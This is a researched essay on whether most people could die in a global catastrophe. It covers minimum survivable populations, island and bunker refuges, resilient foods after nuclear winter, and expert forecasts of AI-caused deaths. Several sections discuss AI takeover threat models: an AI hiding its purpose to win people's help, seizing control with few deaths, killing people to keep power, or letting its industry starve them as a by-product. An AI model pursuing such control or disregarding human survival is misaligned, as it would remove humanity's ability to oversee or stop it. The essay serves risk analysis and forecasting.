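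Estimates of how many people space travel or settlement would require also vary widely. Marin and Beluffi (2018) simulated a starship crew and found that 98 people could be enough if they followed strict rules about who had children with whom. Salotti (2020) estimated that a settlement on Mars would need 110 people to do all the essential jobs, without considering genetics. Smith (2014) recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage lasting several generations, partly to allow for a disaster on the way.

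Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007) combined estimates for 212 species and found a median minimum viable population of 4,169 individuals. This is higher than most of the genetic minimums, partly because it allows for bad weather, disease and chance variation in births and deaths. People can plan marriages, store food and nurse the sick, so they might manage with fewer individuals than wild animals need. But they also need to preserve skills, and a small community could lose its only doctor and only electrician in the same winter.

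Estimates of the smallest population that could survive range from about a hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the assumed length of isolation, level of risk and degree of control over people's lives. A hundred people might last ten years without serious genetic damage, but over a thousand years the group would lose much of its genetic variation and face many chances of an accident.

Some very small groups have survived. Fewer than 30 mutineers and Polynesians settled Pitcairn Island in 1790. Within ten years, violence and illness had killed all but one of the men, yet the population had grown to nearly 200 by 1856. An earlier Polynesian population had disappeared from the same island. On Wrangel Island in the Arctic, a mammoth population descended from at most eight animals survived for about 6,000 years, according to a genetic study by Dehasque and colleagues (2024). Given these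 cases, a minimum population in the thousands seems too strict for bare survival. But small groups that failed left fewer traces, and both islands stayed habitable throughout.

### Refuges in a world that does not recover

Turchin and Green are optimistic largely because the world has about a million islands, tropical and polar, flat and mountainous, so a disaster that ruins one may spare another. If 1,000 remote groups each had an independent 1% chance of survival, at least one would almost certainly survive. People have also adapted to very different places with simple technology, as the Inuit and Polynesians did, although many of their descendants now rely on imported engines and fuel.

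This argument depends on the groups facing separate risks. If the same change could kill every group, having a thousand of them would improve the odds that someone survives much less. An infected ship might reach one island and miss the next, but a lasting loss of sunlight would affect them all.

Turchin and Green consider a hostile AI and suggest that it might not hunt down small groups in remote places, though this could change over time. The side effects of an industrial expansion could still reach Kerguelen even if no machine landed there, and an AI might also use the island for its wind or minerals. Jehn and colleagues did not include AI-run industry among their hazards, and the island rankings assume that people keep their land.

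Turchin and Green suggest that people could retreat to polar mountains or the Himalayan plateau even if the world's average temperature reached about 60°C. They expect the survivors to repopulate the rest of the Earth once it cools. If warming continued, the habitable area would shrink until the last groups had no higher or colder place to move to.

People in bunkers could survive longer, but rock near the surface gradually warms with the climate above it. The bunker must also release the heat given off by people and equipment. For 1,000 people using half a kilowatt each, that is roughly 600 kilowatts, including body heat. Cooling would take more power as the surroundings got hotter.

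Ten years of supplies are roughly enough to outlast a nuclear winter. In an industrial expansion that doubled every year, industry would have grown about 1,000-fold by the time people left the refuge. With a ten-year doubling time, it would have doubled. In either case, waiting would help only if the expansion had stopped or whoever ran it had left some habitable land alone.

A group that could not leave its refuge would eventually have to make its own replacement lamps, pumps, filters and power equipment. That would require mines, workshops and many specialised workers, so the minimum population might depend much more on industry's need for workers than on the need for genetic diversity. No sealed-habitat experiment has tested whether the occupants could make their own replacement parts.

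## Trials and models of producing food when normal farming fails

The islands that would do best in a severe nuclear winter could feed only about 1.5% of humanity, so most people would survive only if they could get food without normal harvests. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argued that they could. Their argument is still the strongest against the claim that most people would die once farming failed.

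In *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025) credit that book with starting the field. Denkenberger later co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), whose researchers have written most of the studies since, including that review. The review uses "resilient foods" to mean foods that could feed a large share of humanity during a catastrophe. Their production has to continue when resources are scarce and reach a large scale before stored food runs out.

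### Five substitutes for a normal harvest

The estimates in the table come from ALLFED's researchers and their co-authors. They assume a severe loss of sunlight with industry still working.

| Food | Possible output | Estimated cost | Time to scale up | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops moved to warmer land | 17% of the normal harvest in the coldest year, instead of 11% | Low, mostly seed and training | About 10 months to the first better harvests | Growth-chamber trial and crop model |
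| Simple greenhouses | About 30% of the world's food needs after the first year | Higher than for outdoor crops | 3 years for 250 million hectares | Ordinary greenhouses, and a model of mass building |
| Seaweed | 45% of demand, including animal feed and biofuel | $0.50 or less per dry kilogram for the first 250 million tonnes a year | 9–14 months | Commercial farms, and a growth model |
| Sugar from wood and straw | All the calories people need, if it used the world's entire wood harvest and crop waste | $0.43–0.91 for a day's calories | Mills start converting after 2 months | Existing biorefineries, and an engineering model |
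| Protein from natural gas | 2% of calories and 7–11% of protein after one year | $1.65–2.81 for a day's calories | 2.5–4.5 years to meet all protein needs | Factories that make animal feed, and an engineering model |

A severe nuclear winter would make much of the tropics as cool as today's temperate farmland, so farmers there could replace maize and rice with potatoes, wheat, rapeseed and sugar beet. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, assumed that potatoes would expand from 1.7% of the world's food cropland to 14%. In their model, a country that would keep a fraction *y* of its normal harvest without switching crops keeps *y*^0.8 by switching. A country that would have kept half its harvest keeps 57%, and one that would have lost everything still has no harvest. The rule comes from a single run of a crop model,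 and they applied it to every country.

*Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trial, in which researchers grew wheat, canola (a type of rapeseed) and potatoes in growth chambers set to the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. The chamber simulating the tropics was at 18 to 20°C, with about a tenth of the light of direct midday sun. Wheat there yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of the world average. Canola and potatoes yielded about as much as on ordinary farms, but each of those results comes from one pot, and the wheat result from six.

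Wheat stems collapsed under their own weight in the chamber that simulated a temperate region. The researchers recovered 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes per hectare by hand, but a combine harvester would miss much of the grain on flattened stems. Wheat in a brighter chamber stayed upright. Existing crop models leave out this kind of failure, so they may overestimate cereal harvests outside the tropics. The tropical result is encouraging, but it comes from a few pots without the pests and storms of a field.

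Simple greenhouses, made of wood or plastic frames covered with clear film, would protect crops from some of the cold. Rivers and colleagues estimate that they would reduce the cooling on tropical land from 12.5°C to 9°C and raise yields by 44%. Their model includes 190 million hectares of greenhouses, nearly 150 times the area that existed in 2019, and factories might not be able to make film fast enough. The film also blocks some light, and García Martínez and colleagues note that in a severe darkening the crops might get too little light to grow properly.

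Seaweed grows on ropes hung between buoys. *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (Jehn, Dingal and colleagues, 2024) modeled tropical oceans and found that seaweed grew faster after larger wars, because more mixing of the water brought up nutrients. The 45% in the table includes animal feed and biofuel as well as human food. According to IFLScience's *Hope you like seaweed because we'll all be eating it*, seaweed would replace 15% of human food, 10% of animal feed and 50% of biofuel. Rivers and colleagues limit seaweed to 10% of people's diet because it contains a lot of iodine and many people digest it poorly.

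Building the farms may be harder than growing the seaweed. Rivers and colleagues assume 2,100 square kilometres of new farms a day, which would take about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope fibre daily, about 300 times the rope output they cite for 2016. As evidence that farms can expand quickly, they cite growers in the South China Sea, who went from almost nothing to 15 square kilometres in eleven years, but the plan requires 140 times that area every day.

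Wood and straw consist largely of cellulose, a chain of sugar molecules that people cannot digest. Factories can break it down into sugar, and paper mills already have much of the equipment. Rivers and colleagues assume that two-thirds of the world's mills would convert. The sugar would provide energy but no protein. García Martínez and colleagues recommend converting a mill as a trial, which would show whether mills could be converted as fast as estimated.

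Some bacteria live on methane, the main component of natural gas. In a tank with oxygen and ammonia, they grow roughly according to

CH₄ + 1.453 O₂ + 0.104 NH₃ → 0.521 CH₁.₈O₀.₅N₀.₂ + 0.479 CO₂ + 1.687 H₂O

where CH₁.₈O₀.₅N₀.₂ stands for the bacteria. Just over half of the carbon becomes food. Workers then dry the bacteria into a powder that is 50 to 80% protein. Factories first made it on an industrial scale in the 1970s, according to the review *Microbes*, and the companies Calysta and Unibio now produce it for animal feed.

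*Methane Single Cell Protein* (García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) estimates how quickly the world could build factories that make protein from methane. A plant making about 100,000 tonnes a year would normally take 87 weeks to build and cost $329 million. Crews working around the clock could finish it in 27 weeks for $481 million. The study assumes that the world would redirect $489 billion a year from industries such as chemicals, power and paper, enough for about 1,000 plants. One author worked for a company developing methane protein.

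People could not live on this powder alone. An adult can safely eat only about 234 kcal of untreated powder a day, because larger amounts contain enough nucleic acid to cause gout and kidney stones in some people. Processing can remove most of the nucleic acid, but researchers still need to test the product's safety in people.

### How many people these foods could feed

Rivers and colleagues combined the five foods in a model of a nuclear winter with 150 Tg of soot. In Xia's simulation of the same war, about 80% of people had no food if trade stopped and people ate half of the feed grain. Rivers's team applied Xia's losses of crops, pasture and fish to the world's food system in 2020 and followed food supplies month by month for ten years. A computer program chose when people would eat each kind of food so as to maximise

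the smallest value, over all months, of (food available ÷ food needed)

This maximizes the food available in the hungriest month. Each person needs 2,100 kcal a day, slightly more than Xia's survival ration. The table shows the share of people who could get that much in the hungriest month if everyone else got nothing. The figures in brackets are the same amounts of food averaged over the whole population. Each row adds a measure to those above it.

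| Measures | Countries do not trade food | Countries trade food |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% (315 kcal) | – |
| Much less waste, no biofuel from crops after 6 months and no feed from them after 12 | 29% (610 kcal) | 52% (1,090 kcal) |
| Saving stored food for the coldest years | 37% (780 kcal) | – |
| Feeding people before animals and fuel plants from the start | 51% (1,070 kcal) | 69% (1,450 kcal) |
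| All five resilient foods | 68% (1,430 kcal) | 109% (2,290 kcal) |

Even without trade or resilient foods, careful use of the remaining food could feed about half of humanity. Resilient foods raise the share of people fed by 17 percentage points without trade and by 40 with it, because trade lets tropical countries export what they grow and coastal countries sell their spare seaweed. Without trade, the sugar and protein factories matter most outside the tropics, where frozen ground rules out most farming.

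Countries differ greatly in how much they could gain from eating their own feed grain. García Martínez and colleagues cite a study that found Argentina could not feed itself at 150 Tg if it kept its present meat and biofuel industries, but could feed almost four times its population if it stopped using crops for meat and fuel.

The Second World War provides some evidence that food production can adapt quickly. British, Belgian and Dutch farmers switched from livestock and cash crops to staples when the war cut imports, and rationing improved the diets of Britain's poorest people. But those farmers had normal sunlight, and Britain still received food from abroad.

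The results with trade and all five foods leave a large margin for error on whether most people would die. The world could lose just over half of that food and still have full rations for half its people, provided the remaining food reached them. But a loss of more than 9% would leave too little for everyone to have a full ration.

Rivers and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound on how many people would survive the famine, because their model leaves out fighting, hoarding, financial collapse, frozen water pipes and the loss of trade in fertilizer and seeds. The model also optimistically assumes that someone has spent $30 million to $300 million on pilot projects and plans before the disaster. However, it omits some foods that could help a little, such as mushrooms and protein pressed from leaves.

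A much smaller disaster could still overwhelm governments. *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) defines such failures as sudden shortages that last for years and affect at least 5 to 10% of the world's food supply. Besides nuclear winter, the paper discusses simultaneous crop failures in several major farming regions and the collapse of the Atlantic current system that carries warm water north. Such a collapse could eliminate half the areas where wheat and maize grow.

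Wescombe and colleagues report forecasts that a nuclear war, an eruption large enough to change the climate, and a collapse of the Atlantic currents each have a more than 10% chance of happening this century, but these are not the chances of most people dying. The world could make up a 10% loss of food by feeding less grain to animals, without building any protein factories. García Martínez and colleagues likewise recommend putting trade and food conservation first if the loss of sunlight is mild.

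### Grain stocks would run out before most new foods arrived

If every harvest stopped, the world's grain would last about seven months at the survival ration. If a tenth of the normal harvest continued, as in the worst years at 150 Tg of soot, it would last about eight and a half months. Relocated crops need around ten months, and seaweed needs nine to fourteen. The first methane plants could open after about seven months, including a month of preparation, but would initially run at half capacity.

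Rivers and colleagues start with more stored food, enough to feed everyone 2,100 kcal a day for twelve months before subtracting waste. They count sugar, soya beans and vegetable oil as well as grain, and estimate stocks as of May, when many countries still have part of the previous harvest. When they left the usual reserves untouched, the 37% in the table fell to 28%.

Some crops would also ripen in the first months after the war, before the deepest cold, and people could eat animals that farmers could no longer feed. These supplies might cover the shortfall if governments began rationing almost immediately. When countries do not trade, the five new foods add 17 percentage points with rationing but only 11 without it, because people have already eaten the stores they need for the coldest years.

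In the model, Nigeria runs short of food within six months if it cannot import any, because its main harvest comes late in the year and it stores little. New crops and seaweed would arrive too late for many people there, even though the country has good conditions for growing seaweed.

Livestock numbers would be hard to reduce quickly because slaughterhouses already run close to capacity. Rivers and colleagues assume slaughter could speed up by only about 10%, so farmers would have to stop breeding animals immediately.

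### When factories, trade or the climate fail

Each food depends on industry, trade and the environment in different ways.

| Food | If industry fails | If food trade stops | If the disturbance continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocated crops | Continue, with much lower yields | Large countries can still move crops within their borders | Work while some farmland has suitable temperatures and light |
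| Greenhouses | No new plastic film | Feed people near the farms | Need new film, and would not help against heat |
| Seaweed | Small farms can use hand labour | Feeds mainly coastal countries | Works while the sea remains suitable |
| Sugar from wood and straw | Stops | Continues in countries with converted mills | Runs short if trees and crops stop growing |
| Protein from natural gas | Stops | Continues in countries with gas and factories | Works while gas lasts and people can replace worn equipment |

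If both sunlight and industry were lost, people would be left with mainly simple ways to produce food. One is growing seaweed, which farmers in Korea did on bamboo structures in the 1600s. People can also press leaves, heat the juice until the protein separates, and dry the protein, although some leaves are toxic. One study estimated that Nigeria could feed 4 to 18 million people this way, using mostly crop waste, but García Martínez and colleagues regard that as an upper bound. Mushrooms grow in the dark on dead wood, but current world production supplies only about 0.2% of the calories people need.

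If industry failed but sunlight stayed normal, farmers could still grow today's crops, with yields about a third to a half lower. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that people could double the world's cropland in less than a year, but clearing forest that quickly takes heavy machinery. A severe loss of sunlight could cut combined wind and solar output by up to 59%, which would reduce electricity supplies even where industry still worked.

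Trade is the weakest assumption behind the figure of 109%. Rivers and colleagues themselves expect most food trade to stop unless countries agree beforehand to keep it going. In the trade model by Jehn and colleagues, many countries lose 50 to 100% of their food imports when sunlight is reduced, because their usual suppliers have lost their crops. Even with ports open, importers would need new suppliers, mainly in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere, and those countries would have to share food while their own people were short of it. Without that sharing, the estimate is 68% at best.

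A longer disturbance would also use up stored food. In Rivers's model, the stores provide about 475 kcal per person a day before waste, more than a fifth of the ration, when spread evenly over the 53 leanest months. None would be left for a second such period. But people would have more time to build factories and breed better crops, so they might survive a steady disturbance if they got through the first few years.

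A growing disturbance could ruin relocated crops one region after another, as the *y*^0.8 rule implies. Protein factories are less exposed because the bacteria grow in closed tanks, away from frost, ultraviolet light and plant diseases. The factories would still need gas, power, oxygen, ammonia and workers who had enough to eat.

### Competition for gas, land and factories

After a war, any factory that could make food would mainly serve desperate people, but in an industrial expansion, machines might use the same gas, builders and equipment. Meeting everyone's protein needs with methane bacteria would take 12 to 25% of the world's natural gas and 26% of its ammonia, according to the methane study. Meeting all their calorie needs would take up to 97% of the gas and 110% of the ammonia. Oil producers now burn off, release or pump back underground enough gas to meet at least half of the protein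 needs, but machines could use that gas too.

Higher gas prices alone could make the food too expensive for many people. At the ten-year average price used in the study, the gas the bacteria consume costs about $0.24 to $0.37 per kilogram of powder. If machines bid the price up tenfold, a day's calories would cost about a dollar more. ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* also warns that richer people and countries could hoard food while poorer ones are priced out.

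Governments already protect some fuel producers' access to crops. US rules require a set volume of biofuel however poor the harvest, so a shortage reduces the supply of food and animal feed. In 2022 the United States turned enough maize into fuel to feed about 600 million people. García Martínez and colleagues recommend making such rules flexible in a crisis. An industry under no limits meant to protect people would have no reason to adopt flexible rules.

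Some of the five foods would face more competition than others. Relocated crops and greenhouses need farmland that machines might cover with solar panels. Seaweed farms could use water that industry did not need, if pollution did not poison it, but they would need enormous amounts of plastic rope. Paper mills and protein plants need the same kinds of industrial sites, power supplies and skilled labour that a rapid industrial expansion would use.

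Yet a larger industry would make it easier to feed people. Methane plants turn about 15 to 20% of the energy they use into food, so one person's survival ration takes roughly 470 to 640 watts. Feeding everyone that way would take a fifth to a quarter of the energy the world uses today, but less than 2% of the energy it would use after industry had doubled four times. Machines that could build factories at that rate could easily build enough to replace the lost farms, but people would eat only if they controlled some of the factories, could pay for the food, or an AI cared enough to feed them.

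## Expert estimates of how many would die

Crop trials and climate models can't establish whether machines would leave people enough gas, land and factories to feed themselves, so researchers have tried to estimate how many people would die by working through scenarios or asking experts for probabilities. Most of these researchers ask about extinction or the death of a tenth of humanity, and hardly any ask about the death of most people.

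### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove this by looking for such a scenario, assuming that an AI was trying to kill everyone and asking only whether it could succeed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusions on the three scenarios they examined.

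| Scenario | Could it cause extinction? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way | Too few weapons to reach everyone, and less ash than after the asteroid impact |
| Engineered disease | The team could not rule it out | Isolated communities might survive |
| Heating by greenhouse gases | Yes, with gases much stronger than carbon dioxide | Nowhere on Earth would stay habitable |

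This was a very demanding test. Vermeer calculates that a disease killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The finding on nuclear war is therefore consistent with Xia's simulation of the largest war, in which 80% of people have no food. The team also accepted that survivors of a collapse would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

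The exception was industrial greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual output of plastic, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat", though they found it unclear how AI would help to cause it. They expected some people to survive faster warming from carbon dioxide, if necessary by moving to the poles.

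Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. They thought an AI would fail unless it had all four of the following: the aim of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to win people's help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep going without people.

RAND did not test a scenario in which industry keeps growing and harms people as a by-product. Extinction would not have to be anyone's goal, and the growth would not have to be hidden if people were already unable to stop it. According to The Sociable, the researchers ruled out unintentional heating on this scale because whoever caused it would have to hide it from human observers. That is a good reason to doubt an accident while governments can still close factories, but in the argument about industrial expansion,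 they no longer can.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) objected that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people. An AI that gained control with few deaths could later cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. If so, the difficulty of killing everyone at once is a poor guide to what would happen after people lost control. The objection doesn't show that an AI could gain control.

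### Deaths after an AI takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths from an AI takeover, guesses that about half of the people now alive would die, on average, if AI systems whose goals go badly against their developers' intentions took over. He puts the chance of extinction in that case at about 25%. He lists three causes of death: an AI might kill people to gain or keep power, its industry might kill them as a side effect, or it might want them dead or changed beyond recognition. He estimated the effect of industrial expansion separately from the other causes.

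He puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people at about 25%, which includes a 15% chance of extinction. He assumes that the expansion would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to prevent it. But he thinks there is an 85% chance that it would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, and about an 85% chance that this would be enough:

0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

That leaves a 28% chance of mass death, which he lowers slightly because some AIs might not want a rapid expansion.

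The other two causes add to the total. If the expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He gives an 8% chance that an AI deliberately kills many people because it wants them dead or altered, including a 4% chance of extinction.

One reader shared much of this reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. That figure raises the chance of mass death to roughly 90% under the same multiplication. The calculation doesn't include harvests, grain stocks or greenhouse gases, so the estimate is mostly about what an AI would want and provides no evidence of how much disruption people could survive.

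John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt, expects outcomes to cluster at the extremes. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or keeps only a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions, and an 8% chance of something in between. If a takeover occurs, he expects it to kill about 89% of people on average.

Levin's main reason is that people would resist desperately if they saw the oceans about to boil. Either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. For billions to die as a side effect, people would have to lose all their power almost instantly. The AI would also have to care enough to avoid killing them deliberately, but too little to protect them from its industry. Levin compares this narrow range with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone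 on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

Greenblatt's 50% and Levin's 89% may differ partly because they count different outcomes as takeovers. Levin's figure matches his other estimates if he counts only the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die, and if about half of people die in the middle group of cases, since (29 + 4)/37 is 89%. Greenblatt also includes takeovers that kill almost nobody.

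Levin's argument is most convincing for sudden and obvious threats. Famine is unlike a plane crash because it usually kills some people in a country and spares others. In Xia's simulations, the share of people without food rises gradually as the soot increases. People might also resist too late if the harm was delayed, as most warming is, or if it reached them as higher bread prices. But Levin gives a good reason to doubt that billions of starving people would tolerate a surviving minority for long.

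### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest set of comparable forecasts comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions about politics and economics. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for persuasive arguments.

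The organisers defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. Hadshar and the institute reported the median answers on AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
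| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert forecast a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, from all causes combined. The median superforecaster put these chances at 9% and 1%.

Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice that of one caused by AI, but put the chance of nuclear extinction at only 0.074%. Dividing the median extinction estimates by the median catastrophe estimates suggests that, roughly, they expected about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 to end in extinction, compared with about one AI catastrophe in six.

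Many participants who gave low estimates argued that scattered populations would be hard to kill. One team pointed to two million people in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, either of which would keep humanity above the threshold. Another thought that even an AI seeking resources would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village, because killing the people there would take great effort and they would pose no threat.

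That is a strong argument against humans being hunted to extinction. It is weaker against extinction from a change in the global climate, and it hardly applies to the deaths of most people, who live in or near large settlements. Some participants considered side effects. One team suggested an AI might remove oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding, and another suggested it might cool the planet to suit its computers. Harmful cooling would take far less industry than removing enough oxygen to kill people.

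After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or transform the economy to a similar degree, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%.

### Forecasts from 2026

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel about an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than 10% of people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. AI is a capable assistant in 2030 if progress is slow, but if progress is rapid, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work, which an automated industrial expansion would require.

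| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, at 15%. Some participants doubted that AI would kill as many as 10% of people, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first. An expansion that doubled every year would leave governments little time to act.

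Some prominent AI researchers are much more worried. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The panel's median expert put the chance of a far smaller disaster by 2050 at half that, even with rapid progress. Christiano had warned in 2023 that rapid industrialisation could wreck the human habitat. He also wrote that without better alignment methods, people would probably lose control of superintelligence permanently, and "If that happens then most people could die."

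### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that existential risk includes irrecoverable collapse and some lasting dystopias as well as extinction. Leaders in AI safety surveyed in February 2026 gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That figure isn't a forecast of deaths, because people could live long lives after losing control of the future.

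Greenblatt's percentages also apply only if a takeover happens. His 25% chance of extinction would match the tournament experts' 3% if the chance of a takeover were 12%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% if it were 1.5%. Two people could therefore agree about what would follow a takeover and still give extinction forecasts that differ eightfold.

Whether a disaster counts can also depend on how quickly people die. A decline that halved humanity over 60 years would remove about 6% of people in each five-year period, so it might never meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. Greenblatt counts extinction at any time within 300 years of a takeover. An expansion that doubled every ten years could kill most people too slowly to meet the tournament's definition, but well within Greenblatt's time limit.

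The estimates also differ because they are based on different assumptions about intent and duration. RAND studied deliberate attempts at extinction and considered whether people could survive a single nuclear winter. Remote communities are much more likely to survive one bad decade than damage that keeps growing. But an AI indifferent to people would have no reason to pursue the last survivors.

In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and discussion, to find out what else divided people (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Existential catastrophe was defined as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million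 or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

Rosenberg's team also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. This question is much closer to the claim that most people would die. The median concerned participant gave it a 32% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. The concerned group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being, the median estimates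 were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

The two groups also started from different precedents. Sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived. Those extinctions support the idea that a more capable species can be deadly, but people hunted many of the animals, so the extinctions are weaker evidence about harm from industry.

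### Forecasts without past cases

Nobody can check forecasts of the death of most of humanity against thousands of past outcomes, as weather forecasters can with theirs, so the tournament's organisers scored long-range forecasts by how well participants predicted one another's answers. Superforecasters did better than experts on this test, mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small group who have often discussed forecasts together, so their higher scores may not reflect greater accuracy.

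The participants' short-range forecasts provide a limited check on their estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers reviewed 38 questions whose answers had become known. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%.

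This counts against low risk estimates that depend on slow AI progress. It does not show that the high estimates were right, because accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. The 38 questions also covered topics such as test scores and energy technology, so they are a poor test of whether someone can predict a famine.

Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy on the short-range questions, but it can hide disagreement among forecasters. One commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reported that the middle 90% of tournament answers on AI extinction by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to 37%. Another warned that the survey's results depended on who attended the summit where its respondents met, since many critics of the field would not have gone.

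Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that discussion did little to narrow the range, as neither side in the tournament had changed the other's views much after four months. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, particularly on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

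The arguments behind these forecasts are therefore more useful than the percentages, because researchers can use other evidence to test the assumptions in them, such as whether remote communities could feed themselves in a changed climate. Experts could also estimate how many people would die after a specified loss of cropland, sunlight or fertilizer, which would not require them to predict what an AI would want. Agronomists and famine researchers have experience with smaller losses, and they could check part of their reasoning whenever a harvest failed.
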